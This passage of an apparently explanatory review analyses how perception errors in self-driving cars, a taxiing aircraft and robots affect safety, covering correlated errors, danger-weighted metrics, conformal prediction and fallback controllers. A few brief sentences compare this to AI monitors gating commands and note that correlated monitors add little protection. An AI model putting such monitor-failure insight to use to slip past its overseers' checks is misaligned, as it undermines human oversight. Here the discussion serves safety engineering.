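With a pedestrian on the sidewalk, the probability of stopping correctly falls as the car's maximum speed rises. For a given maximum, it also falls as the initial speed rises, with one small exception. A fast car covers more ground between readings and can change its speed by only one unit per step, so it has fewer chances to recover from an error. Errors affect a car that starts slowly much less, because the network would have to output "empty" several times in a row before the car became hard to stop.

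The exception is the car that starts at speed 10, which does slightly better than one that starts at speed 9. Slowing by one unit at every step, it travels 10 + 9 + ... + 1 = 55 cells and stops exactly in cell 56. It therefore has to slow down at all ten steps. In the first nine, an "object" report is wrong but has the right effect, because the controller slows down for objects too. Only the last step, from speed 1 to a stop, requires the report "pedestrian". The probability of success is

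$$\left(\tfrac{12}{15}\right)^9 \times \tfrac{10}{15} \approx 0.09$$

The paper prints 0.895, but the decimal point is misplaced and the value should be 0.0895. If "object" reports had not slowed the car, it would have needed ten correct readings in a row to stop, and the probability of that would have been 0.017. Mistaking pedestrians for objects lowers any accuracy score for the network, but here it makes the car about five times as likely to stop, given that the network can err.

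If the sidewalk has an object on it but no pedestrian, the controller slows the car to speed 1, and a single false "pedestrian" report at the last moment is then enough to stop it. A car with a maximum speed of 1 correctly keeps driving with probability 13/15, or about 0.87, the lowest for any maximum speed. Faster cars are less likely to stop by mistake, for the same reason that they are less likely to stop when they should.

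Engineers often tune a detector for safety by maximising its recall, the share of real pedestrians that it reports. This usually lowers its precision, the share of its pedestrian reports that are correct. Badithela and colleagues tried several combinations of recall and precision on a car with a maximum speed of 5. High recall made the car more likely to stop, whether or not a pedestrian was there, and high precision made it less likely to stop in either case.

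Their formula for building a confusion matrix from precision and recall shows how large the trade-off can be. Take a car already moving at speed 1, so that only the last reading matters. With a recall of 95% and a precision of 60%, it stops for 95% of pedestrians but also stops at 32% of the places without one. With a recall of 60% and a precision of 95%, it stops at under 2% of those places but fails to stop for 40% of pedestrians. Neither setting satisfies all the requirements, so someone has to decide how many unnecessary stops to accept to avoid missing one pedestrian. The formula also treats the three true states as equally common, so its precision figures would not hold where pedestrians are rare.

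### Errors that persist from frame to frame

The figure of 0.09 assumes that the network's errors at different steps are independent, as if the network drew a new label at random each time. Real errors often persist across steps, as in the earlier fog example.

If the network instead picked one label at the start and kept it for all ten steps, the car would stop whenever that label was "pedestrian", which has a probability of 10/15, or 0.67. A persistent "object" label would slow the car to a crawl but never stop it. The confusion matrix is the same in both cases, but the probability of success differs by a factor of more than seven.

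Persistence of errors helps this car because its controller needs the right kind of report at every step, but it hurts a controller that needs only one such report. Suppose a car brakes fully, and in time, if any of five readings shows a pedestrian, and each reading misses her with probability 1/3. If the errors are independent, the car fails only when all five readings miss her, which has a probability of $(1/3)^5$, or 0.4%. If an error in the first reading persists through all five, the probability of failure is 33%.

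Most real cases lie in between. In the table below, the miss rate stays at 1/3 and only the probability that one miss follows another changes.

| Probability that a miss follows a miss | Average run of misses | Failure if one correct reading in five is enough | Failure if all ten readings must be correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 (independent) | 1.5 frames | 0.4% | 98% |
| 1/2 | 2 frames | 2% | 95% |
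| 4/5 | 5 frames | 14% | 74% |
| 1 (persistent) | Unending | 33% | 33% |

An engineer who adds readings as a safeguard is therefore relying on their errors being independent. Going from one reading to five reduces failures from 33% to 0.4% in the first row but has no effect in the last. The same arithmetic applies when several monitors check one command. A second monitor adds little if it misses the same commands as the first.

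*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) tested how the persistence of errors affects real driving software. The researchers connected Apollo, an open-source driving system, to a simulator and replaced Apollo's perception module with a program that added chosen errors to the true objects before passing them on. In one set of tests, the car approached another vehicle and followed it to a red light. The program switched at random between detecting that vehicle and missing it, and the researchers varied both the share of time in which it was detected and the average length of each spell.

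The share of runs without a collision rose with detection frequency up to about 75%, then stayed flat. The length of the gaps in detection mattered much more. The car could avoid a collision even when it detected the other vehicle in only a small share of frames, as long as each gap was short.

A test with a jaywalking pedestrian gave the opposite result. The program detected her in every frame but sometimes lost track of her, so the software treated her as a new object. Without a history of her positions, it could not estimate her speed or predict that she would cross the car's path. Safety declined as these losses became more frequent, and the car did not brake for her when they occurred in nearly half of the frames. The vehicle in the first test was always directly ahead, so the car could respond to its position alone, but it also needed the pedestrian's direction and speed. Brief, frequent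 errors can be harmless in one scene and dangerous in another, but a matrix that counts each frame separately gives both the same score.

*The missing link* (2021), which sets out how to argue that a perception module is safe enough, points out that hazards result from sequences of errors, while engineers measure the module frame by frame. It therefore requires an explicit formula that bounds the probability of a dangerous sequence from the probabilities of single-frame errors. In its example, a car misplaces an oncoming vehicle in several successive frames, misjudges its speed and turns left in front of it. Rain can cause the whole series of errors, so the formula has to differ between wet and dry conditions. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) also treats correlation between successive observations as the main technical difficulty in bounding the effect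 of failed detections, and makes its safety margin more cautious to allow for it.

### A plane on a taxiway

The pedestrian model uses an invented matrix and a simple imaginary road. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) applies the same approach to an experimental system that Boeing was developing to steer planes along taxiways. Its neural network, TaxiNet, uses an image from a camera on the plane to estimate how many metres the plane is from the centre line and how many degrees its nose points away from that line. The system fails if the plane strays more than 8 metres from the line or turns more than 35 degrees from it.

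A chain needs a finite list of states, so the researchers divided position into five classes (the centre and two on each side) and heading into three (straight, left and right). They then ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images with known positions and counted its errors. It put 62% of the images in the correct position class and 70% in the correct heading class.

Take a plane that is on the centre line but heading right. The controller should turn it left. If the controller turns it further right, the model counts this as a heading failure. Two combinations of reports lead to that action:

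- TaxiNet correctly places the plane on the centre line but reports that it is heading left. The probabilities are 0.842 and 0.107.
- TaxiNet places the plane left of the line and reports that it is heading left or straight. The probabilities are 0.010 and 0.484.

The probability of failure in this one step is therefore

$$0.842 \times 0.107 + 0.010 \times 0.484 \approx 0.095$$

or about 9.5%. For a plane on the centre line that is heading left, the same calculation gives only about 0.6%. TaxiNet recognised 96% of left headings but only 52% of right headings, which Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest may be due to the position of the camera. The overall heading accuracy of 70% gives no hint of this difference.

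A planned journey starts on the centre line with the plane pointing straight. From there, the tables give a 61% probability that the controller correctly keeps straight on, a 27% probability that it turns right and a 12% probability that it turns left. After a mistaken right turn, the plane is right of the line and heading right, and the probability that the controller turns it right again is 3.7%. The probability of a heading failure within two steps is therefore about 0.27 × 0.037, or 1%. A model checker can extend this calculation to as many steps as the engineer wants. For 30 steps, it took less than a tenth of a second on a laptop.

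The researchers also added a run-time check, which tries to recognise images that TaxiNet will misjudge. Using a separate set of images, they looked for patterns of activity inside the network that accompanied large errors. If a new image produces one of these patterns, the system discards it and takes another. Of the 11,108 images, 82.1% passed. Heading accuracy on those images was 76%, a rise of only six percentage points, yet the one-step failure probability for the plane heading right fell by half:

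$$0.909 \times 0.048 + 0.010 \times 0.368 \approx 0.047$$

The reason is which errors the check removed. When the plane heads right, a report of "left" leads to failure in about 85% of cases, while a report of "straight" does so in only 1%, because the controller usually just keeps going. The check cut the first kind of error from 10.7% of right-heading images to 4.8%, and the second only from 38% to 32%. (Keeping straight on is not harmless, since the plane drifts right, but the next reading may correct it.)

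Discarding images creates another risk, that the plane never gets an acceptable image and has to stop. In the model, the plane stops after ten failed checks in a row. If 17.9% of images fail independently, this should happen about once in 30 million attempts. But successive images show the same taxiway in the same light. If the cause of a failed check lasted through all ten images, the plane would stop on 17.9% of attempts. The very low probability of stopping that Păsăreanu and colleagues report therefore depends on the same independence assumption as the pedestrian model.

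Every probability in the chain is also an estimate from a finite sample. TaxiNet reported "left" for 211 of the 1,972 images in which the plane was heading right, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 12%. The researchers accounted for this uncertainty by using a program that calculates a confidence interval for the failure probability. The intervals were narrower with the run-time check than without it. However, the program could not handle more than four steps within its two-hour limit, and it handled four only because the researchers left out transitions that never occurred in the data. TaxiNet reported "right" for none of the 2,101 images in which the plane was heading left, but the true rate could still be about one in 700.

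### Weighting errors by their danger

If one error is 85 times as likely as another to cause a failure, a score that counts them equally is a poor measure of safety. Several researchers have therefore designed scores that weight each error by how dangerous it is.

Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022), in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, give each object a weight based on how far away it is, how close it will pass if nothing changes speed or direction, and how soon. Each of these three quantities gets a score of

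$$\kappa_i = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{x^2}{Z^2}\right)$$

where $x$ is the distance or time and $Z$ is a limit beyond which the object no longer matters. The combined weight is

$$\kappa = 1 - (1-\kappa_d)(1-\kappa_r)(1-\kappa_t)$$

so an object counts fully if any one of the scores is 1. Suppose that the limits are 20 metres for both distances and 8 seconds for the time, and that two cars are each 15 metres away. One is approaching and will pass within 2 metres in 2 seconds, which gives it a weight of almost exactly 1. The other is driving away and has a weight of 0.44, based on distance alone. Missing the first car therefore costs a detector more than twice as much as missing the second, whereas the usual measure, average precision, treats the two misses alike.

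Ceccarelli and Montecchi ranked nine detectors on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, using 1,500 combinations of limits. The new ranking differed from the usual one in 567 of the 1,500 cases when a detection had to be within half a metre of the true position, and in 1,425 when it had to be within 4 metres. The detector with the best average precision often lost first place, but the gaps between the leading detectors were small. In one case, a detector led by 0.889 to 0.886 on the usual measure and trailed by 0.926 to 0.929 on the new one. The choice of detector can therefore depend on the measure, but differences this small are weak evidence that the new winner would cause fewer crashes.

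Distance and direction are also only a rough guide to what the controller will do. In the TaxiNet example, no one could tell from a formula based on the size of an error that "straight" is much safer than "left". *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) measures how much a detector's errors would affect the driving. The measure gave less weight to distant objects, although no one had programmed it to do so. When its assessment of a scene differed from that of standard measures, people preferred its assessment 79% of the time, but people may misjudge which errors a particular controller can tolerate. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) provides a more direct test by comparing both distance-weighted and planner-based measures with driving outcomes such as the number of collisions.

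A weight can also come from the closed loop. *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (2022) calculates the risk of a given error in a given state, including its effects on later steps, much as a model checker works backwards from failure. Developers can use this risk during training so that the network learns to avoid the most dangerous errors first. The weights are specific to one controller, however, so a change to the braking rules would require new ones.

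### One matrix or several

A single confusion matrix averages over all the conditions in the test data. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) reports that TaxiNet estimated heading correctly in 91% of bright images but only 54% of dark ones. Suppose that half of all journeys take place in each kind of light, that errors within a journey are independent, and that the system fails only if all five readings in a journey are wrong. The pooled error rate is 27.5%, which gives a failure probability of 0.16%. Calculating the failure probability for each condition and then averaging gives 1.0%, more than six times as much, with nearly all the failures in the dark. The pooled figure is too low because a plane with one wrong reading is probably in the dark, where another is more likely.

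Watson and colleagues therefore build a separate chain for each condition and join the chains in sequence, so that the model can represent a plane passing from sunlight into shadow partway through a journey. They also derive rules that bound the probability of failure when the length of the journey and the order of the conditions are not known in advance. The separate chains account for errors that persist because of a condition, but only if an expert has listed that condition and there are test images for it. The model still treats errors that persist for other reasons, such as a dirty lens, as independent.

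Distance matters in a similar way, since a detector usually does better with nearby objects. *Evaluation Metrics of Object Detection for Quantitative System-Level Analysis* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2023) uses a separate confusion matrix for each 10-metre range of distance. The paper tested YOLOv3, an object detector trained on ordinary photographs, on images from nuScenes. At low speeds, using separate matrices roughly doubled the calculated probability that the car would meet its requirements.

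The second change was to count images instead of individual pedestrians, because a car does not need to see every member of a group to stop. Within 10 metres, the detector found 31 of 152 pedestrians (20%), but it found at least one pedestrian in 27 of the 101 images that contained any (27%). Counting images also raised the calculated probability of success.

Even so, a car with a maximum speed of 1 met its requirements only about 20% of the time. Badithela and colleagues attribute this to the use of a single camera, a detector not trained on such images, and the lack of tracking between frames. In a further test with randomly generated matrices, the probability of meeting the requirements came close to 1 only when the detector recognised more than 99% of pedestrians. Tracking would probably help a real car do better with a weaker detector, but it would also make each reading depend on the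 last, and this kind of chain does not represent that dependence.

Using a separate confusion matrix for each distance range can still make a system look safer than it is. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) identifies two ways this can happen. One is sampling error, which grows as engineers divide the same images among more matrices. For example, a car that needs ten correct readings in a row fails about 10% of the time if each reading is 99% reliable and about 18% of the time if each is 98% reliable. A detector that made five errors on 500 test images could plausibly have either reliability.

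The other problem is that the states are coarse. Suppose a detector recognises 95% of pedestrians at 10 metres and 75% at 20 metres. A matrix for the whole range might give 85%, which is too optimistic for a car whose last chance to brake is at 20 metres. Cleaveland and colleagues replace each probability with an interval wide enough to cover both problems, using a statistical model of how detection changes within the range. A model checker then finds the lowest probability of safety that the intervals allow. They prove that, with high probability, this estimate is no higher than the true probability of safety. In simulated tests of automatic emergency braking, their estimates were conservative, as intended, while those of simpler methods were not.

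The proof still needs test data that represents the conditions in which the car will drive. Păsăreanu and colleagues likewise assume that the TaxiNet images are independent samples from the conditions of use and that those conditions do not change. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) proposes a way to test this. Engineers verify a system with data from one environment, then collect more data in a new one and calculate how confident they can be that the original model still holds there. If confidence is low, the verified probability may not apply in the new environment. A new controller can also change the data, even in the same place, by taking the car to positions that were rare in the original test images.

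## Controllers built to tolerate perception errors, and how they performed in tests

Engineers can reduce a controller's failure probability by improving the perception network or by designing the controller on the assumption that the network will sometimes be wrong. Some of these error-tolerant controllers keep a safety margin large enough for the worst expected error, some choose actions based on a set of possible states instead of a single network output, and some switch to a simpler system when the network seems to have missed something.

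### A margin for the worst error

Suppose a car is approaching a parked truck and must stay at least 5 m away from it. The controller sets the car's speed directly and limits it, in metres per second, to half the remaining margin in metres. At 25 m from the truck, the margin is 20 m, so the car may travel at up to 10 m/s, and its speed falls to zero as it nears the 5 m limit. If the distance estimate can be wrong by up to 4 m, the controller can stay safe by assuming that the truck is 4 m closer than reported. At a reported 25 m, it then allows only 8 m/s.

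Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, extended this idea to more complicated systems. They describe the system by

$$\dot{x} = f(x) + g(x)u$$

where $x$ is the state, $f(x)$ is how the state changes without any action, and $g(x)u$ is the effect of the action $u$. A barrier function $h(x)$ is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. Its rate of change has a part that does not depend on the action, written $L_f h(x)$, and a part that does, $L_g h(x)u$. With perfect perception, the controller may take any action that satisfies

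$$L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u \ge -\alpha(h(x))$$

Here $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. The condition lets $h$ fall quickly when the system is far inside the safe set but does not let it fall at the edge. In the truck example, $h$ is the distance minus 5, $L_f h$ is 0, $L_g h$ is −1 and $\alpha(h)$ is $0.5h$.

The measurement-robust version uses the estimate $\hat{x}$ and subtracts a penalty for its possible error:

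$$L_f h(\hat{x}) + L_g h(\hat{x})u - \epsilon\left(K_f + K_\alpha + K_g\|u\|\right) \ge -\alpha(h(\hat{x}))$$

The number $\epsilon$ is the largest possible distance between the estimate and the truth. The Lipschitz constants $K_f$, $K_\alpha$ and $K_g$ are the most that $L_f h$, $\alpha(h)$ and $L_g h$, respectively, can change per unit change in the state. Multiplying each constant by $\epsilon$ gives the most that the controller could have misjudged the corresponding quantity. The size of the action, $\|u\|$, appears because a strong action chosen for the wrong state can do more damage than a weak one. In the truck example, $K_\alpha$ is 0.5 and the other two constants are zero, so the penalty is 4 × 0.5 = 2, which lowers the speed limit from 10 m/s to 8 m/s as before.

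If $\epsilon$ is too large, no action may satisfy the condition. Dean and colleagues show that a suitable action exists as long as

$$\epsilon < \max\left\{\frac{\|L_g h(\hat{x})\|}{K_g},\ \frac{\alpha(h(\hat{x})) + L_f h(\hat{x})}{K_\alpha + K_f}\right\}$$

The first term is large when the action strongly affects safety, and the second term is large when the system would stay safe without any action. The network's developers can also use the formula to find the states that tolerate the least error and collect the most training images for them. However, the proof requires a limit on the error in every state, while developers usually measure a network's average error.

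Dean and colleagues tested the method on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that must not tip too far. When they subtracted a constant 0.2 from the measured tilt angle, the vehicle left the safe set with an ordinary barrier function but stayed inside it with the measurement-robust one. The same happened when a model trained on 800 camera images estimated the vehicle's position and tilt. The largest error in the robust controller's run was 0.201, just above the 0.2 it was designed to tolerate, so the proof did not strictly apply to that run. *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2021) later reported supporting results from experiments on a real Segway.

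Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, criticise this approach because the designer must know $\epsilon$ in advance, and because a measurement-robust barrier function may not exist even when an ordinary one does. If the real error exceeds $\epsilon$, the proof gives no fallback guarantee. They instead use a penalty that grows with $\|L_g h\|$, the influence of the action on safety, at a rate the designer chooses. The system then stays in the original safe set when errors are small, and can stray only a limited distance outside it when they are larger. The designer still needs a bound on the error to know which guarantee applies.

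In a simulation, a robot in a corridor was told to follow a path that wove beyond the walls, with errors chosen to make the robot seem further inside than it was. An ordinary barrier function failed with an error of only 0.1. A large penalty kept the robot safe, but at that error it stayed near the middle of the corridor and hardly tried to follow the path. The guarantee that the new method works wherever an ordinary barrier function does also requires that there be no limit on the action, but a real car can brake only so hard.

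### Why a wrong class is harder

These methods suit errors with a measurable size, such as 4 m or 0.2 radians, but a misclassification has no such size. If an engineer codes "empty" as 0 and "pedestrian" as 1, any $\epsilon$ below 1 rules out the network ever confusing the two. An $\epsilon$ of 1 allows for the possibility that it could always confuse them, so the controller would have to slow down at every sidewalk, whatever the network reported.

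The proof by Dean and colleagues also assumes that the estimate changes smoothly with the measurement, but a class label changes abruptly. If the network gives "pedestrian" a probability of 51% in one image and 49% in the next, the report can change from "pedestrian" to "empty" even if the images are almost identical. A distance reading can also jump from 20 m to no car at all if the detector loses the car ahead. An AI monitor's verdict on a command has the same problem, because the gate has no intermediate values between "safe" and "dangerous" to use as a margin.

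A controller can allow for misclassifications if the classifier reports every plausible class. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for building these sets of classes so that they contain the true class with a chosen probability.

The sidewalk classifier gives a probability to each of "pedestrian", "object" and "empty". An engineer who wants the set to contain the true class 90% of the time first collects, say, 99 labelled images that the network did not train on. The engineer scores each image as 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the true class, so worse mistakes get higher scores, and then finds the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the set for a new image includes every class with a probability of at least 15%, because those classes would score at most 0.85.

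| Network's probabilities (pedestrian, object, empty) | Most likely class | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, 5%, 90% | Empty | Empty |
| 20%, 70%, 10% | Object | Pedestrian, object |
| 30%, 30%, 40% | Empty | All three |

The method works because, if the new image comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This is true however bad the network is, though a bad network will produce large sets. In general, with $N$ calibration images and a permitted error rate $\epsilon$ (now a probability instead of a distance), the rule is to take the score with rank $(N+1)(1-\epsilon)$, rounded up.

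In the third row of the table, a controller that used only the most likely class would speed up, while one that used the whole set would slow down because a pedestrian might be there. For the second image, slowing down is right for both remaining classes until the last cell before the sidewalk. In that cell, no single action suits both classes, and the engineer will presumably choose to stop.

The 90% figure is an average over all images. If only 5% of images show a pedestrian, sets that always leave out "pedestrian" could still contain the correct label 95% of the time. An engineer can avoid this by computing a separate threshold from pedestrian images alone, but a 99% guarantee then requires at least 99 of them, and a guarantee of at most one miss in a million requires at least 999,999. With fewer images, the rule puts "pedestrian" in every set.

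### Calibrating a robot for whole rooms

A guarantee for one image also does little to ensure a safe journey, in which the controller may act on hundreds of images. In *Perceive With Confidence*, Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024) therefore calibrated a walking robot's perception over whole rooms. The robot had to cross an 8 m by 8 m room without hitting any chairs. A pre-trained network drew a box around each chair it detected, and a planner chose a route through the remaining space.

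For calibration, the researchers simulated 400 rooms with one to five chairs each, using computer models of real furniture. In every room, they ran the network from 2,000 positions that the planner might use. For each room, they then found the smallest enlargement that made the boxes fully enclose all the visible chairs from all 2,000 positions. This gave each room one score, set by its worst view.

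The researchers accepted failure in 15% of rooms. Under the simple conformal rule, they would have used the 341st smallest of the 400 scores, but they chose a somewhat higher one so that the guarantee would hold with 99% probability over the choice of calibration rooms. The resulting enlargement was 0.75 m.

Boxes this large could block most of a small room, so the robot combines its views as it moves and treats a place as occupied only if every view so far has put it inside a box. The area marked occupied therefore shrinks quickly. This is safe only if no view wrongly leaves out part of a chair, since a single such error would mark that part as free for the rest of the run. The calibration accounts for this by requiring the boxes to be large enough from all 2,000 positions at once. With a planner that stays in the free space and never enters a state from which a collision is unavoidable,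 the robot should cross at least 85% of new rooms safely, provided they come from the same distribution as the calibration rooms.

More calibration data made the robot less cautious. In one comparison, the researchers divided 400 rooms between further training of the network and calibration. With 200 rooms for each, the enlargement was 0.64 m and the robot reached its goal in 94% of tests. With 300 for training and 100 for calibration, the enlargement was 0.93 m and the robot reached its goal in 76%. The extra training did not make up for the wider margin needed with fewer calibration rooms.

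### When the planner changes the error rate

Dixit and colleagues compared their method with conformal calibration that averaged over positions as well as rooms. This version enlarged the boxes by only 0.05 m. Their planner chooses intermediate goals by adding the cost of reaching a point to the estimated distance from there to the final goal. The researchers then gave the estimated distance ten times as much weight, keeping the network, the calibration and the type of room the same.

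| Calibration | Weight on remaining distance | Runs with a misdetection | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average case | 1 | 54% | 14% |
| Average case | 10 | 64% | 2% |
| Every position | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Every position | 10 | 2% | 0% |

A misdetection here means that the space the planner considered free overlapped a real chair at some point in the run. The average-case version had a target of 15% but did much worse, for two reasons. First, errors build up over a run. If each view had a 15% chance of an error and the errors were independent, ten views would include at least one error 80% of the time. Second, the controller takes the system to states that differ from those in the calibration data, a problem called closed-loop distribution shift. Using a calibrated network can itself cause this shift, since larger boxes make the planner choose different routes.

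Because only the weight changed, the comparison helps isolate the second problem. The robot visited positions further from those used in calibration, and the misdetection rate rose by ten percentage points. With 100 rooms per setting, this rise could be due to chance. Even so, the experiment illustrates why a perception error rate depends on both the network and the controller. An engineer who changes only the planner may need to measure the error rate again.

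The fall in collisions from 14% to 2% is much harder to attribute to chance. Collisions became rarer even though misdetections became more common, because an overlooked chair causes a collision only if the robot's route passes through it. The first planner had about one collision for every four runs with a misdetection, and the second had about one for every 32. Someone who compared the planners by misdetection rate would have chosen the one that collided seven times as often. But the second planner's low collision rate depended on routes that happened to avoid the overlooked chairs, and a different arrangement of furniture could remove that advantage.

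Calibration over every position avoided both problems in these tests because its guarantee does not depend on the route. However, the guarantee does not cover moving obstacles and applies only to objects' locations. Dixit and colleagues leave uncertainty about object classes, such as "pedestrian" or "bicyclist", to future work.

They also tried the method on a real robot in 30 arrangements of four to eight chairs. The method avoided collisions in 90% of the trials, while the average-case version collided in half of them and had a misdetection in every one. The 90% is above the guaranteed 85%, but 27 successes in 30 trials are consistent with a true rate from about 73% to 98%. Most of the real arrangements probably also had more than five chairs, the maximum in simulation, so the guarantee did not strictly apply to them.

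### How wrong the network may safely be

The methods so far start from the network's errors and determine how the controller should respond. In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021) instead start from the controller and work out which errors it can tolerate. Suppose a car is 1 m to the left of its lane's centre. If the controller would still steer it back towards the centre for any reported offset between 0.4 m and 1.6 m, it can tolerate network errors of up to 0.6 m in that position.

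Hsieh and colleagues divide the possible positions and headings into cells and fit a linear formula in each. The formula predicts the network's typical output, including any consistent bias, from the true position and heading. An optimisation program then searches for the output closest to this prediction that would make the controller break the safety requirement. The distance to that output is the safe radius. The formulas and radii form an abstraction, a simplified description that can replace the network in a proof. A program checker can confirm that the controller's code is safe for every output the abstraction allows.

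Nobody can prove that the real network's outputs always stay within the safe radius, so the researchers measured how often they did. They simulated an electric car that used the network LaneNet to find its lane. With the finest division into cells, over 90% of the outputs were within the safe radius in several cells, but almost none were near the centre of the lane. The requirement there was that the car's tracking error must never grow, and almost any mistake makes it grow when it is already close to zero. A car that is centred and pointing straight is in little danger, so this failure came from an overly strict requirement, not dangerous perception. A simulated farm robot driving between rows of crops showed the same pattern.

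The results also improved when the test images showed only two-lane roads instead of three types of road. Hsieh and colleagues warn against reading the share of outputs within the safe radius as a probability of safety, because that share depends on how the testers chose the images. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* adds that researchers had not studied how well such abstractions work when visual conditions differ from those used to build them.

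An abstraction gives the possible reports for a known true state, but a moving car has only the report. Miao and colleagues' system therefore works backward from the report to compute a set of true states that could have produced it. It then picks the riskiest one, such as the state in which the car ahead is closest, and the controller acts as if that state were true.

They prove that this keeps the car safe under two main conditions. The set must always contain the true state, and any action that is safe in a riskier state must also be safe in a less risky one. The second condition is reasonable for following a car or keeping to a lane, but it would fail with a truck close behind, because braking hard for a car that might be near could cause a crash if that car were far away.

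Miao and colleagues learned the sets from about 5,000 pairs of true states and reports, collected during three hours of simulated driving in 20 weather conditions. They tested 54 scenarios, which combined three tracks, six weather conditions and three steering controllers. The car was safe in all 54 with perfect perception, but with the real networks it was safe only in the nine with clear skies. In the other 45, it either hit the car ahead or left its lane. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe. Journeys took on average 2.8% longer than with perfect perception, so the car did not stay safe by driving very slowly.

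The results differed greatly between the steering controllers, even though all three used the same networks and the same correction.

| Steering controller | Unsafe scenarios before correction | Safe after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Pure Pursuit, which steers towards a point further along the path | 15 | 6 |
| Stanley, which steers by heading and distance from the lane centre | 15 | 12 |
| Simplified kinematic steering | 15 | 15 |

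This makes 73% a poor summary of how well the correction works, because a different choice of controllers could have raised or lowered it considerably. According to Miao and colleagues, the correction failed in the remaining 12 scenarios because the set did not contain the true state. On separate test data, the set contained it 91.2% of the time. A journey includes hundreds of readings, so many of the successful runs probably also had moments when the set missed the true state and the proof did not apply. The car may have recovered because those moments were short.

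### A fallback that does not need the class

Every method above depends on knowing something about how a neural network errs. In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) argue that safety should not depend on such knowledge at all. In their design, a complete self-driving system drives the car, while a separate safety layer watches for obstacles that the main system has missed. The safety layer contains no neural network. It uses lidar, which measures distance with laser beams, and a geometric rule that engineers can analyse completely.

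The rule compares neighbouring laser points from the ground upwards. On a flat road, the line from one point to the next is almost level. If the slope suddenly changes by more than 10 degrees, the beam has hit an obstacle. Bansal and colleagues use the beam angles and the sensor's height to calculate the smallest obstacle that the rule is certain to detect at each distance. With the lidar settings from a public dataset of real drives, that obstacle was less than half a metre tall at every distance up to 75 m.

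The car brakes if the safety layer detects an obstacle that could be in the car's path before the car can stop, and the main system has not detected it. The safety layer does not classify obstacles, so it cannot misclassify them. Bansal and colleagues point out that a car can avoid a collision if it knows which space is occupied, whatever occupies it.

The car must also drive slowly enough to stop within the distance at which detection is certain. The speed limit is

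$$v = \sqrt{(aL)^2 + 2aD} - aL$$

where $a$ is the car's maximum safe deceleration, $L$ is the longest computing delay and $D$ is the distance available for stopping. Suppose the car can brake at 6 m/s², the delay is half a second, and the engineer keeps 5 m of the lidar's 75 m range in reserve. The car may then drive at about 26 m/s, or 94 km/h. Bansal and colleagues estimate that haze cuts the lidar's range to a tenth, which would lower the limit to about 12 km/h. In dense fog the range would fall to a hundredth, less than the reserve, and the car could not drive at all.

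The researchers tested the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes from the dataset. Of about 98,000 labelled objects, 7,565 were far enough away for the rule to apply and posed a risk of collision. An automatic comparison found 163 that the detector might have missed. The researchers inspected these by hand and concluded that 153 of the labels were wrong, usually because the box was larger than the object. The other 10 were labels of a single vehicle, which the detector had split into two parts. They therefore counted no misses. However, many of the 7,565 labels show the same objects in successive frames, so they are much weaker evidence than 7,565 separate encounters would be.

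The main drawback of this design is that it may stop the car needlessly. A detector that ignores class cannot tell a child from an empty cardboard box, and Bansal and colleagues did not model the parts of their detector that reduce false alarms. False alarms would have to be extremely rare, because a detector that checked ten frames a second and raised one false alarm per million frames would make the car brake hard for no reason about once every 28 hours of driving. As Oboril and colleagues noted, hard braking can cause a crash when another car is close behind. Even a correct intervention interrupts the journey until the main system recovers, because the safety layer cannot drive the car around the obstacle.

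Bansal and colleagues accept this trade. Their safety layer leaves the main system in control unless that system misses an obstacle the car could hit, and they consider classification useful for driving well but unnecessary for avoiding a crash. Supporters of corrected perception can reply that the fallback has gaps too. Its guarantee covers stationary obstacles and those moving away, but not a pedestrian stepping into the road or an oncoming car. It also depends on laser beams returning to the sensor, which very dark, transparent or mirror-like surfaces can prevent. The car often needs to classify a moving obstacle to predict where it will go.

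The two approaches can work together. Corrected perception handles ordinary driving, and the fallback catches what it misses. A backup protects a coding agent's work in a similar way to the lidar layer, but it would not help if the agent sent a file to a stranger.

### Small tests and rare failures

Most of these tests used simulators because they let researchers repeat a dangerous situation safely and know the true state exactly, but the errors are also simulated. Miao and colleagues adjusted their networks on images from one simulator, then learned and tested the correction in the same simulator. Their results show that the correction can learn the errors that simulator's fog causes in those networks. Real fog, a dirty lens or an unusual vehicle could cause errors that were not in their data. Bansal and colleagues deliberately inserted the missed obstacles into their driving simulation.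 This is a fair test of whether the fallback reacts, but it doesn't measure how often real networks miss obstacles or whether the same conditions would prevent the lidar from detecting them.

Hardware trials avoid some of these problems, but they are usually small and run at low speeds. The robot in the chair experiment moved at no more than 0.8 m/s, slow enough to stop almost at once. A car has much less time to observe an object again and correct a misclassification.

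Small tests also cannot measure rare failures. If a system completes $n$ independent trials without a failure, its true failure rate could plausibly be as high as about $3/n$. The absence of collisions in the 100 simulated rooms is therefore compatible with a true collision rate of 3%. To show that a car fails in fewer than one in 100,000 journeys, engineers would need about 300,000 journeys without a failure, all in conditions like those of ordinary use.

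## What accident investigations and recalls of driverless cars show

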